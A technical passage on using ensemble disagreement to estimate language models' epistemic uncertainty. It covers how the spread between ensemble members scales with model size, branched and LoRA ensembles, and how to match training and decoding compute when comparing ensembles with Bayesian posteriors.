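Disagreement measures compare ensemble members with each other, not with the correct distribution, so they miss mistakes that all members share. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated how much of a language model's error can be revealed by averaging, and how that amount changes with model size and the amount of training the models share.

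### Splitting a member's loss

A model's average loss is the entropy of the true next-token distribution, here called the floor $E$, plus a reducible part, which is the epistemic uncertainty if the model is calibrated. Let $\bar L$ be the average loss of the members and $L_{\text{ens}}$ the loss of their combined prediction. Adding and subtracting $L_{\text{ens}}$ splits the members' reducible loss:

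$$\bar L - E = \underbrace{(\bar L - L_{\text{ens}})}_{\text{spread}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{ens}} - E)}_{\text{shared part}}$$

The spread is what averaging recovers. The shared part is the error that remains in the average.

In "My friend has lost her keys" again, "Mon amie" is certainly right, so the lowest possible loss is zero. Suppose one member gives "amie" a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.4. Their losses are 0.32 and 1.32 bits, which average 0.82. The averaged prediction gives "amie" 0.6, for a loss of 0.74 bits. This 0.74 is the error the members share, and the remaining 0.08 is the spread between them, so disagreement accounts for only about a tenth of the error. Adding members won't reduce the shared error if their average probability stays near 0.6.

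With the geometric average, the spread equals $-\log Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of the averaged probabilities before rescaling. In the example, $Z = \sqrt{0.8 \times 0.4} + \sqrt{0.2 \times 0.6} = 0.912$, so the spread is 0.13 bits. This doesn't depend on the right answer, so one can compute it for any new input, but for the same reason it doesn't measure the shared part. If both members give "ami" and "amie" 0.5 each, the spread is zero whether the sentence is ambiguous or the members have failed to use the word "her".

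### Where shared errors come from

Some shared errors come from the limits of the model family. A model that predicts each word only from the previous one can't learn that "her" earlier in the sentence makes the friend a woman. A hundred such models, each with unlimited training text, would converge on the same word-pair frequencies and agree perfectly. A weight posterior has the same problem because it covers only the possible weights of one network. With more data, it narrows around the best of those weights, even if they predict poorly. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of linear models on a strongly nonlinear problem, where a typical ensemble counts the resulting error as aleatoric uncertainty.

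Averaging can reduce this error a little, because the average of several models can fall outside the family they belong to. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) note in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* that averaging decision trees with one split each can produce a more complex tree.

They also argue that, for large neural networks, the limits of the model family matter less than the bias that training introduces. A big enough network can represent almost any function, but regularization and a finite dataset bias every training run in a similar way. They demonstrate this with a deep ensemble on a one-dimensional regression problem. For small inputs, the true function oscillates rapidly and the data contain almost no noise. The networks all smoothed out these oscillations, so the ensemble wrongly reported little epistemic uncertainty and a lot of noise.

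The training data can also cause shared errors. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs an extreme case in which all the training inputs are of one type and their labels are coin flips. The test input is of another type, and its label depends on a hidden bit that the training labels don't reflect. The uncertainty about that label stays at one bit however much more of the same data one collects, but a single example of the other type removes it. The translator trained only on text about information technology, which turned "Schaue um dich herum" into "Switches to paused", is in a similar position. More text of that kind would hardly help it, but a modest amount of everyday German might.

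Young proves that disagreement can understate or overstate uncertainty here. If training determines the prediction completely, disagreement between members falls to zero while the uncertainty stays at one bit. If training leaves the prediction open, the members keep part of their random starting weights, and their disagreement grows with the size of those weights, which the user chose. In Young's theory, doubling the starting weights quadruples the variance between members without adding any information about the task.

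Mixing model families reduces shared error but doesn't remove it. In *Wrong Together* (2026), several language models simulated survey answers. Disagreement between them predicted errors in the differences between estimates better than errors in the estimates themselves, which makes sense because an error common to two estimates cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The models were wrong in the same direction, since subtracting each question's typical error, estimated from seven countries, cut the average error in other countries from 0.194 to 0.129.

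### How the two parts change with model size

To measure the spread in language models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues needed several models that differ by little more than a random seed. Pythia, Delphi and DataDecide, three families of research models, provide these at many sizes. DataDecide includes versions trained on two web-based datasets, C4 and Dolma. They also paired models of similar size from two generations of Alibaba's Qwen. They compared 72 groups of public models, the largest with 671 billion weights per member, and trained their own small character models, which predict text one byte at a time.

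They fitted power laws to both quantities. If the spread is proportional to $N^{-\gamma}$ for models with $N$ weights, $\gamma = 0.2$ means that a model with ten times as many weights has 37% less spread.

| Family | Members | Millions of weights (spread fit) | Exponent of spread | Exponent of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 6–10 | 14–405 | 0.138 | 0.191 |
| DataDecide (C4) | 3 | 76–1,280 | 0.162 | 0.253 |
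| DataDecide (Dolma) | 3 | 191–1,280 | 0.152 | 0.246 |
| Delphi | 3 | 447–9,715 | 0.200 | 0.313 |
| Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3 | 2 | 543–14,770 | 0.118 | 0.222 and 0.247 |
| Character models | 2–3 | 0.9–170 | 0.082 | 0.164 |

The spread shrinks with model size in every family, but the reducible loss shrinks faster, so the spread is a larger share of the reducible loss in larger models. For the public models, a tenfold increase in size cuts the spread by 24–37% and the reducible loss by 36–51%.

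The spread between models is still a small share of their reducible loss. The smallest Delphi models had an average loss of 0.665 nats per byte (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With an assumed floor of 0.334, their reducible loss was 0.331. The spread, scaled up to an unlimited number of members, was 0.031, or 9.3% of the reducible loss. For the largest Delphi models, the reducible loss was 0.113 and the spread was 0.016, or 14.4%. The share rose from 8.1% to 11.7% across the Pythia sizes, and from 5.3% to 11.8% for DataDecide models trained on C4. So even in an unlimited ensemble of this kind, the spread would leave more than 85% of the reducible loss unexplained.

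The slow decline in spread seems to come from hard tokens. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted tokens by difficulty, the disagreement between Pythia models fell quickly with model size on easy tokens and slowly on hard ones, so hard tokens made up a growing share of the total. The spread could also be several times higher on unusual text, such as chess games, folk tunes, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, than on web text. Training data and context length mattered less. In the character models, the spread changed little once each model had seen 25 bytes of text per weight.

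The weak point is the floor, because nobody knows the true entropy of web text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues extrapolated it from the loss curves of 28 ensembles, with a best estimate of 0.317 nats per byte and a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The top of the range is the loss of the best model they tested, which the true floor can't exceed. The shares above use 0.334, and any lower floor would make them smaller. The spread doesn't depend on the floor, but the upward trend in the shares does. For the public families, the share would stop growing with size if the true floor were below a threshold between 0.14 and 0.20, depending on the family.

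Extrapolating further is riskier. At a trillion weights, the fitted curves predict shares between 13% and 33%, depending on the family, and varying the floor within its range moves the Qwen estimate between 17% and 42%. These curves assume that the spread and the shared part each follow a power law. Assuming a power law for the total reducible loss instead fits about equally well, but eventually gives a share above 100%, which is impossible. Model size and training data also grew together in Delphi and DataDecide, so their exponents reflect both changes, not size alone.

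### Why larger models disagree less

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that disagreement shrinks in larger networks and proposed an explanation. He divided 24 image classifiers into groups, averaged the predictions within each group and compared the averages. With larger groups, the averages were more alike, and comparing them was slightly worse at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The mutual information of all 24 models is the disagreement between the groups plus the disagreement within them. Larger groups move more of the disagreement into the groups, where comparing averages can't detect it.

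Kirsch suggests that a wide network does something similar when it averages over many of its own units. In ensembles of ten small digit classifiers, wider networks disagreed less even though their accuracy hardly changed. He then learned ten masks for one wide network, each keeping only some of its weights. The ten resulting sub-models disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks. Kirsch writes that this fits his hypothesis but doesn't prove it, and his tests on larger vision models gave mixed results.

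Internal averaging alone can't explain the language-model results. If a model ten times larger behaved like an average of ten times as many sub-models, the spread would fall about tenfold and the shared part would stay the same. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a much smaller fall in spread and a larger fall in the shared part, so bigger models must also be learning things that no member of a smaller ensemble has learned.

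*Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi et al., 2025) measured disagreement between models, as mutual information, for deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, IVON and Markov chain sampling, mostly on images. Disagreement usually fell as a power law with more training data, but it rose with dropout and an optimizer that seeks flat regions of the loss. As model size grew among image networks with 12 to 60 million weights, disagreement rose under IVON and stayed roughly flat under dropout. In vision transformers, it fell slowly with model size.

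Rosso and colleagues present these results as scaling laws for epistemic uncertainty and conclude that a meaningful amount of it remains even with large datasets. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues reply that the laws describe only the part that disagreement can reveal. That seems right, given how much the results depend on the training method. Changing the optimizer can increase disagreement about a fixed set of images, but it should not increase epistemic uncertainty about them.

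Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2, a small pretrained language model, with LoRA and a Laplace approximation over the adapter. The measured uncertainty stayed flat however much fine-tuning data they used. They attribute this to pretraining, which used so much text that the fine-tuning set hardly matters by comparison. A posterior over a translation model's adapter may therefore show the same uncertainty after a hundred thousand sentence pairs as after a thousand.

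### Is spread a better error signal than entropy?

An average over a corpus doesn't show whether the spread is high on the inputs where a model is wrong. To test this, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth and defined the true error on each context as the average divergence from its prediction to the members' predictions. They then measured how well three scores predicted this error: the spread, the entropy of one member's prediction, and a linear probe, meaning a small regression model trained on one member's internal activations. The table shows $R^2$, the fraction of the variation in error that each score explains, for the largest models tested in each family. A negative value means the score predicts the error worse than always guessing the average.

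| Family | Spread | Entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.351 | 0.265 | 0.100 |
| DataDecide | 0.273 | 0.127 | −0.083 |
| Qwen | 0.536 | 0.096 | −1.349 |
| Delphi | 0.347 | 0.116 | −1.591 |

At these sizes the spread predicts the error best in every family, though it explains at best about half of the variation. The probe may have done so badly because it had only 1,152 training contexts per family. Among the character models, however, entropy predicted the error better than the spread at every size. This may be because small models are so far from the lowest achievable loss that most of their entropy comes from their own error. As models improve, more of the entropy comes from real ambiguity, which the spread doesn't measure.

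The choice of stand-in probably favours the spread. The stronger model used as the stand-in was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 for Qwen and a larger Delphi for Delphi. A mistake that a whole family has learned from its training data doesn't count as an error when the stand-in makes it too. The spread did best on Qwen, one of the families with a related stand-in.

Malinin and Gales found that total uncertainty identified bad translations better than disagreement between models did. But ambiguity also lowers translation quality, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a target that leaves out ambiguity.

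### Members that share part of their training

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much late branching reduces the spread between models. They trained character models of six sizes on 200 bytes of text per weight and branched them after 1, 5, 25 or 125 bytes per weight, or 0.5% to 62.5% of the way through. Each copy saw the same remaining text in a different order. They compared the spread of each pair with that of two models trained separately from the start.

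Let $R$ be the fraction of the independent spread that a branched pair keeps, $b$ the point of branching and $T$ the full length of training. The fitted law is

$$1 - R \approx 0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

If the pair shares half of its training, the loss is $0.5^{0.445} \times 0.857 = 0.735 \times 0.857$, or 63%. The pair saves only 25% of the training compute, because it takes $0.5 + 2 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ units and two separate runs take 2. In general, $M$ members that share a fraction $f$ of their training save $f(1 - 1/M)$ of the compute.

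| Training shared | Spread lost | Compute saved, two members | Compute saved, four members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 5% | 7.5% |
| 25% | 46% | 12.5% | 19% |
| 50% | 63% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 78% | 40% | 60% |

The exponent is close to one half, so the spread falls steeply at first, and sharing a tenth of the training removes almost a third of it. The last row corresponds to the four members made from 1.6 training runs in the earlier discussion of late branching, which keep only about a fifth of the spread. That row is an extrapolation because the latest branch in the experiment came at 62.5%. The law must also break down when the members share nearly all of their training, because it predicts that identical copies keep 14% of the spread when they have none.

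We can use the law to compare two ways of spending the compute of two full training runs. A group of $M$ independent models recovers $(M-1)/M$ of the spread that an unlimited number would, so two models recover half. Branching halfway through training gives three models for the same compute, but they recover two-thirds of the 37% of the spread that arises after the branch, or about 25% of the total. That is half as much as the two independent models recover, and three models take more compute to run than two.

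In the five larger sizes, pairs that started from the same weights and separated after 0.5% of training kept 90–95% of the spread between independently trained models. Fort and colleagues found that starting weights made more difference than data order in image classifiers. In these language models, varying either one is enough to produce most of the spread, and a long period of shared training reduces it.

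The evidence is somewhat limited. Each size had one parent model and one independent reference, and the largest model had only 170 million weights. The fit excludes the smallest model because its earliest branch had slightly more spread than the independent pair.

### LoRA ensembles

Training only adapters reduces the spread further. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze the character models at the latest branching point and trained two LoRA adapters on the remaining text. The adapter pairs kept 9–18% of the spread between independently trained models, while pairs that continued training all their weights kept 25–38%, two to four times as much. Even with the rank raised to half the network's width, the adapters had less than half the spread of the full branches.

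At every size and rank, two averaged adapters also had a higher loss than a single model that had continued training all its weights, so their low spread did not mean that little error remained. The comparison does not isolate the effect of rank, because the adapters started with a fresh optimizer and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues chose the adapters' learning rate on a small model without adjusting it for larger ones.

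Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (*LoRA-Ensemble*, 2024) seem to find the opposite. They compared up to 16 adapters trained on one pretrained network with an ensemble of fully fine-tuned networks. On photographs from 100 classes, the adapters reached 82.5% accuracy and the full ensemble 79.8%, and the adapters were better calibrated. On images of skin lesions, the adapters also disagreed on the label more often than the fully fine-tuned networks did.

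Much of the conflict comes from the different baselines. Mühlematter and colleagues found that their fully fine-tuned members, which all started from the same pretrained network, stayed close to it, so their ensemble is a kind of late branching. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared adapters with models that shared no training. The tasks also differ, and an adapter has more to change when it learns a new classification task than when it continues with ordinary text.

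The two groups also measured diversity differently. On the photographs, a single fully fine-tuned network had a loss of 1.181 and the ensemble of 16 had 0.745. With adapters, the corresponding losses were 0.671 and 0.587. If the single networks are typical members, the spread as defined here was 0.44 for full fine-tuning and 0.08 for the adapters. On the skin images, the spread was also larger for full fine-tuning, at 0.60 against 0.23. Part of the larger spread arises because averaging reduces overconfidence, and the adapters were less overconfident to begin with. On the photographs, a single adapter had a lower loss than the ensemble of fully fine-tuned networks, so the adapters' advantage there comes more from better members than from diversity.

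For someone with one pretrained model and a classification task, adapters can be the better ensemble. But the adapters all inherit that model's errors, and revealing some of those errors requires independently pretrained models.

### Rewarding members for disagreeing

If shared training reduces the spread, rewarding disagreement might restore it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this with a late-branched copy, adding a term to its loss that favoured predictions unlike the parent's. At the strongest setting, the spread rose to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its previous value. But the average loss of the two models also rose, cancelling 93–106% of the added spread across four model sizes.

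For the smallest of these models, the combined pair's loss fell from 1.5346 bits per byte without the reward to 1.5340 with it. Two independently trained models reached 1.5118. The reward at this setting made the pair worse at every size when their probabilities were averaged in the ordinary way.

The spread is the gap between the members' average loss $\bar L$ and the ensemble's loss $L_{\text{ens}}$. Pushing a member away from a good prediction raises $\bar L$ but barely changes $L_{\text{ens}}$, so the spread grows while the error the members share stays the same. A larger spread is evidence of better coverage only if the members remain about as accurate as before.

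### What follows for posteriors around one solution

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues take the branching results as a warning about methods that build a distribution around one trained model, such as SWAG. This is plausible. If two copies that separate late in training have less than a third of the spread of independently trained models, models sampled around one endpoint probably have little spread too. Fort and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers.

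But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues didn't draw from any weight posterior, so there is no measured value of $R$ for SWAG, Laplace or IVON. The law doesn't supply one, because the spread of a Gaussian depends on its width, which the user can change through $\lambda$. A wide enough Gaussian would match the spread of an ensemble, but the experiment with the diversity reward suggests that it would do so mostly by making each drawn model worse. This has to be tested for each method by reporting the average loss of the drawn models along with their spread.

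The LoRA results also support the earlier suggestion that an ensemble of adapters has less advantage over a single Gaussian, which would fit what Daheim and colleagues saw in translation.

### From next-token loss to translations

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues only measure predictions for the next token of existing text, but small disagreements between models on each byte can add up over a whole output. Averaging the predictions of the three largest Delphi models gains about 0.011 nats per byte, or 1.3 nats over a 120-byte sentence. The combined prediction therefore gives the sentence about 3.7 times the probability that the individual models give it on (geometric) average. This may not lead to a better translation, since more probable outputs are often not better.

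The share that averaging reveals could also be quite different in translation. A source sentence settles most of the content of its translation, while web text leaves open what the writer will say next, so the floor should be lower in translation. All members can also make the same errors, such as copying the source, as probably happened when Malinin and Gales gave German input to their English-to-French ensemble.

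Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had every member predict the same fixed text, so a member that gave another word a higher probability still continued from the original one. When members translate separately, each continues from its own words, so an early difference can grow over the rest of the sentence.

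## What a compute budget includes and how to match it

An ensemble that beats a single model has usually also used more compute. Deciding which method is better requires knowing how much of each resource they used, because two methods can match on one resource and differ fourfold on another.

### Where the compute goes

The training budget covers all compute used before the first query. This includes training the models, fitting a posterior after training, running trials to choose the learning rate or the width of the posterior, and training any ensemble members that were later discarded.

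The decoding budget covers the compute used on each query to generate candidates, run one or more members for every token of every candidate, and evaluate utilities to choose among them.

Memory and latency are limits rather than totals. If four models don't fit on a GPU, using little compute doesn't help. Latency depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. With pooling, four members can generate in parallel on four machines, but so can four copies of a single model, with the candidates split between them. Token-level averaging is harder to parallelize. Daheim and colleagues note that fitting all the members on one GPU can be hard, and that spreading them over several adds a lot of communication.

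The table shows what $M$ members cost before decoding starts, leaving out tuning.

| Method | Training runs | Sets of weights to store |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 1 |
| Gaussian posterior with one variance per weight | about 1 | 2 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 1 to 1.5 | $M$ |
| Late branching after a fraction $f$ of training | $f + M(1-f)$ | $M$ |
| Deep ensemble | $M$ | $M$ |
| Ensemble of LoRA adapters | $M$ fine-tuning runs | 1, plus $M$ adapters |

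Adapters save the most memory. Four of the adapters that Daheim and colleagues trained together add 3.7 million weights to a model with 2.5 billion, or about 0.15%.

One training run can take more compute than another. Daheim and colleagues trained translation models with the variational optimizer IVON. They sampled the weights from the posterior twice per training step for the smaller models, but only once for the largest, to save compute. Each sample needs its own gradient, so a step with two samples can take about twice the gradient compute of an ordinary step.

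Tuning also uses compute, which is easy to overlook. A deep ensemble can reuse one model's settings for every member, while a posterior usually adds its own settings. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) compared nine ensembling methods on image classification in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*. For the Laplace approximation, they searched for the best noise scale on held-out data, averaging over five networks. The best value ranged from 0.004 to 6.8, depending on the network, the dataset and whether they randomly cropped the test images, so a value from one setup is a poor guide to another.

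IVON's $\lambda$ takes less compute to tune because one can change it after training. For fine-tuning, Daheim and colleagues trained with a $\lambda$ of $10^7$ and then drew models with $10^9$, because that worked better. Finding such a value requires trial decoding but no new training run.

### Four members and three ways to decode

Suppose we want to compare four members with a single model that generates 40 candidates. The settings below are those Daheim and colleagues used for the translation models they trained from scratch. A member pass is one member processing one complete candidate.

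| Method | Candidates | Member passes | Utility evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Pooling, 10 candidates per member | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Separate scoring, 20 candidates per member | 80 | 80 | 1,600 |
| Token-level averaging | 20 | 80 | 400 |

If each of $M$ members generates $K$ candidates, pooling the candidates takes $(MK)^2$ utility evaluations, and scoring each member's candidates separately takes $MK^2$. Token-level averaging generates $K$ candidates in total, which takes $MK$ member passes and $K^2$ utility evaluations.

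Pooling uses the same amount of generation and scoring as the single model. Separate scoring uses the same number of utility evaluations as the single model but generates twice as much text. Token-level averaging uses twice as many member passes as the single model and a quarter of the utility evaluations.

A single model can match the compute of either of the other two methods if it generates 80 candidates and we change how it scores them. To match separate scoring, it can divide them into four groups of 20 and score each group by itself, for 1,600 evaluations. To match token-level averaging, it can compare each candidate with only five others, for 400 evaluations. Comparing against these baselines shows whether a gain comes from having different weights or just from generating more text.

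How much the mismatches matter depends on how much compute the similarity score takes. Daheim and colleagues matched their methods on utility evaluations. They also timed decoding on a task that turns a list of restaurant attributes into a sentence, using 1,846 test inputs and BERTScore as the similarity score.

| Method | Generating candidates (seconds) | Scoring (seconds) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
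| One model, 40 candidates | 5,824 | 402 | 6,226 |
| Pooling, 4 × 10 candidates | 5,472 | 408 | 5,880 |
| Separate scoring, 4 × 20 candidates | 5,881 | 418 | 6,299 |

Scoring took less than 7% of each method's decoding time, so using equal numbers of utility evaluations matched only a small part of the decoding budget. Scoring would take a larger share if a language model judged each pair of candidates, since each evaluation would then take much more compute.

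Separate scoring generated twice as many candidates as the single model in almost the same time, probably because a GPU can generate several outputs for one input in parallel. Comparing compute by number of passes can therefore give a different result from comparing it by measured time, so it is best to report both.

Long inputs make compute unequal for pooling too, because every member has to process the input separately. If an article has 500 tokens and each summary has 25, a single model that processes the article once and generates 40 summaries handles 1,500 tokens. If four members generate ten summaries each, they process the article four times and handle 3,000 tokens in total. The difference is small when the input is a short sentence.

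### Total cost over the life of a model

A training run happens once, but its cost can be spread over all the queries that the model later serves. Let $T$ be the compute for one training run, $c$ the compute that one member uses per query, and $Q$ the number of queries before somebody replaces the model. A deep ensemble of $M$ members and a posterior with $M$ draws then cost

$$C_{\text{ensemble}} = MT + QMc, \qquad C_{\text{posterior}} = T + QMc$$

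The decoding terms are identical, so the ensemble always costs $(M-1)T$ more. Spread over the queries, that is

$$\frac{(M-1)\,T}{Q}$$

per query, which shrinks towards zero as the model gets more use. The table shows the total cost of an ensemble of four relative to four draws from a posterior. The left column is $Qc/T$, the decoding compute of one member over its lifetime, in units of one training run.

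| $Qc/T$ | Ensemble's cost divided by posterior's cost |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.99 |
| 0.1 | 3.14 |
| 1 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 1.01 |

We can use the training setups of Daheim and colleagues to estimate roughly when a real system's decoding compute equals its training compute. We assume that training on one sentence pair takes three times as much compute as generating one sentence, since training also computes gradients. Their largest translator saw 3.9 million pairs up to 20 times, which is equivalent to generating up to 234 million sentences. If each member generates ten candidates per query, one member's decoding compute equals its training compute after at most about 23 million queries. The test set had only 3,003 sentences, so decoding added very little compute, and the ensemble used almost exactly four times as much in total as the posterior.

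With fine-tuning, decoding compute catches up with training compute much sooner. For one of their translation tasks, they trained adapters in a single pass over 206,122 examples, and by the same estimate decoding catches up after about 62,000 queries. On the test set of 8,079 sentences, an ensemble would use about three times as much compute as a posterior.

So training compute should be equal when a model will answer few queries, as with a research prototype or a model retrained every week. Decoding compute should be equal for a translation service that handles millions of sentences a day, because three extra training runs add little to its total compute. But the team still needs enough compute for those runs up front, and the formula doesn't help if it has enough for only one.

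A group of $M$ members that each generate as much as a single model uses $(M-1)c$ more compute per query than that model, no matter how many queries are served. For a heavily used model, this is most of the extra compute that both ensembles and posteriors need. Pooling can avoid it by splitting the single model's 40 candidates among the members.

The formula also leaves out tuning. Drawing four models from a posterior takes less compute than training four ensemble members only if the posterior's extra tuning takes less compute than three training runs. IVON may meet this condition, but SWAG did not in the experiments of Jordahn and colleagues, because its learning rate required a long search.

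### Choosing what to hold equal

No single way of matching compute is fair for everyone, because users of these methods have different limits. Each way is suited to a different question and needs its own baselines.

| What is equal | Question | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | What should one do with a fixed training budget? | One model that uses the whole budget |
| Decoding compute | Once training is paid for, which models are worth running? | One model that spends all the passes on extra candidates |
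| Both | Does weight uncertainty help at no extra cost? | One model with the same training and decoding; a snapshot ensemble |
| Nothing (plot quality against cost) | Which method is best at each budget? | Every method at several sizes, including one model |
| Quality | How many independent models is a method worth? | Deep ensembles of every size from one upwards |

To match the training compute of a four-model ensemble, the single model must get the compute of four training runs. That compute could go toward longer training, more data, three tuning runs, or a larger model, which the next sections cover. A posterior method could use the same budget to fit four Gaussians, each around a separate solution.

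Matching the number of trained networks is not always enough. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (Prastalo and Jablonka, 2026) examines how often a chemistry classifier changes its prediction for a molecule after retraining on a different sample of the data. The paper compares bagging, which trains networks separately on bootstrap samples, with a method that trains two networks together and penalizes them for disagreeing. When both methods used two networks, joint training had a median of 45% fewer changed predictions. Compared with bagging five networks, the two jointly trained networks did better on five of eight test datasets and worse on three.

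They describe the comparison with two networks as matched in compute. But in their method both networks process both batches at every step, for a total of four passes. Bagging makes two passes per step with two networks and five with five. If all the methods train for the same number of steps, the comparison with five networks is the closer match, and their method's advantage there is much smaller.

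When methods are compared at equal decoding compute, the most important baseline is a single model that uses the whole budget. Ashukha and colleagues tested this kind of baseline in image classification by averaging one classifier's predictions over several random crops and flips of each image. On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, it came close to a plain deep ensemble that used the same number of passes. The equivalent in translation is to generate more candidates from the single model.

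Daheim and colleagues match both training and decoding compute when they pool ten candidates from each of four draws from the Gaussian posterior and compare the result with one model that generates 40. Where a training step used two draws, the match in training assumes that the single model was trained the same way. They also build a snapshot ensemble from the checkpoints of one run, which needs no extra training. Their deep ensemble takes four training runs, so the comparison with it matches only decoding compute. A gain over the single model takes no extra compute if it comes from the Gaussian posterior, but a gain from the deep ensemble still has to be weighed against other uses of the three additional training runs.

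Plotting quality against compute avoids choosing one budget in advance and can show that the ranking of methods changes with the budget. Ashukha and colleagues found that methods that collect their members along one training run matched the quality of deep ensembles with two to five times fewer passes over the training data. But these methods needed many more members to do so, and prediction took up to 25 times as much compute. Which approach looks better therefore depends on whether the comparison counts training or prediction compute.

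Such plots take a lot of work to do properly. Ashukha and colleagues suspect that each method's best settings change with the budget, but they kept the original settings because searching again at every budget was too much work. A method can then look bad at small budgets only because its settings came from an experiment with a large one.

### The deep ensemble equivalent

It is hard to tell from a difference of 0.02 in loss whether a method is much better or slightly better. Ashukha and colleagues convert such differences into a number of independently trained networks. The deep ensemble equivalent of a method with $k$ members is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that does at least as well:

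$$\text{DEE}(k) = \min\left\{\, l \ge 1 \;:\; \text{CLL}_{\text{ensemble}}(l) \ge \text{CLL}_{\text{method}}(k) \,\right\}$$

The calibrated log-likelihood (CLL) is the average log-probability of the correct answers after tuning each method's temperature. For fractional ensemble sizes, CLL is linearly interpolated between the neighbouring whole-number sizes.

In an invented example, deep ensembles of one, two and three networks have calibrated log-likelihoods of −0.80, −0.70 and −0.66, and a posterior with 20 draws reaches −0.68. The posterior's score is halfway between those of the two- and three-network ensembles, so it is equivalent to an ensemble of 2.5 networks.

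The reference curves came from training 128 networks for each combination of four architectures and two small-image datasets, and 50 for ImageNet. Snapshot ensembles and a sampler with a cyclical learning rate came closest to deep ensembles. SWAG and a related method did worse, and dropout, the Laplace approximation and a variational Gaussian did worst. Most of the methods needed dozens of members to match a few independent networks.

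The measure holds quality equal, so it can be combined with the cost formula. Since nobody can train half a network, the posterior in the example competes with an ensemble of three. The posterior costs $T + 20Qc$ and the ensemble $3T + 3Qc$, so the posterior is cheaper only if

$$Q < \frac{2T}{17c}$$

For the large translator estimated above, that is about 2.8 million sentences. Beyond that, the ensemble uses less total compute despite its extra training, because it runs 17 fewer models per query.

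The measure has some weaknesses. It is defined to be at least one, so a method that is worse than a single network still scores one. It also depends on how good the reference ensemble is. On one dataset, about 70 snapshots scored as highly as 100 independent networks, and Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the independent networks had not trained for long enough. The measure also doesn't count training compute unless one adds it as above.

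The same definition could work for translation with a quality score such as COMET in place of the log-likelihood, as long as every method uses the same decoding settings. The reference curve would have to be fairly precise, though, because if ensembles of three and four models translate almost equally well, a small random difference in score can change the equivalent by a whole model. Ashukha and colleagues handle this by also computing the equivalent with the ensemble's score shifted up and down by one standard deviation.

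### Equal tuning of temperature

A model's confidence depends partly on the softmax temperature, a constant that divides its raw scores before they become probabilities. A higher temperature flattens the distribution. Choosing the temperature takes only a little held-out data after training, and applying it adds almost no compute at prediction time.

Ashukha and colleagues found that the ranking of methods by log-likelihood could change with the temperature. At each method's best temperature, ordinary networks mostly caught up with dropout, the Laplace approximation and a variational Gaussian on three of their four small-image architectures. For deep ensembles on ImageNet, random crops at test time lowered the log-likelihood at the default temperature but raised it at the best temperature. They recommend comparing log-likelihoods only at each method's best temperature. To find it without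 giving up training data, they split the test set into random halves, tuned on one half, measured on the other, and averaged the results over five splits.

Lin and colleagues' results on Bayesian LoRA, which puts a distribution over a language model's adapter, show how much this baseline can matter. The numbers below are calibration errors, in percentage points, for a 7-billion-weight model on six sets of commonsense questions.

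| Benchmark | Plain adapter | Plain adapter, tuned temperature | Bayesian LoRA, four draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande-S | 30.8 | 12.8 | 4.9 |
| ARC-C | 26.1 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| ARC-E | 8.9 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| WinoGrande-M | 24.9 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| OBQA | 9.8 | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| BoolQ | 7.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Average | 18.0 | 6.4 | 5.0 |

Tuning one number gives about nine-tenths of the average improvement and needs only one pass per question. The Bayesian adapter is still better on four of the six sets, and more accurate than the plain adapter on all of them. But without the middle column, the whole gain would appear to come from the posterior, when most of it is available without extra passes.

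Tuning the temperature can't entirely replace the ensemble members. It changes the model's confidence in the same way on all inputs, so it can't distinguish an ambiguous sentence from one the model hasn't learned to translate.

Translation involves two more settings of this kind. The sampling temperature controls how varied one model's candidates are, and $\lambda$ controls how much the models drawn from a posterior differ. Both change the hypothesis set. If researchers tune $\lambda$ but leave the single model at its default sampling temperature, the posterior may score higher only because its candidates are more varied, and a higher temperature might have given the single model the same variety. Each method should therefore get the same number of tuning trials on the same held-out data.

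### Measured costs of Bayesian adapters

The compute formula assumes that fitting a posterior takes one training run and that $M$ draws take $M$ times the compute of one model. Lin and colleagues measured how well these assumptions hold for adapters. The table gives their measurements relative to a plain adapter on one of the question sets.

| Method | Training time | Peak memory | Prediction time |
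|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 4 passes | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Checkpoints of one run, 3 members | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Deep ensemble, 3 members | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bayes by Backprop (an early variational method), 4 draws | 4.19 | 1.05 | 4.6 |
| BLoB (a variational method for adapters), 4 draws | 1.11 | 0.95 | 6.3 |
| Laplace, last layer only | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.9 |
| Laplace, whole adapter | 1.12 | 1.00 | 4.36 |
| Bayesian LoRA, 2 draws | 1.23 | 1.00 | 1.52 |
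| Bayesian LoRA, 4 draws | 1.23 | 1.00 | 2.79 |

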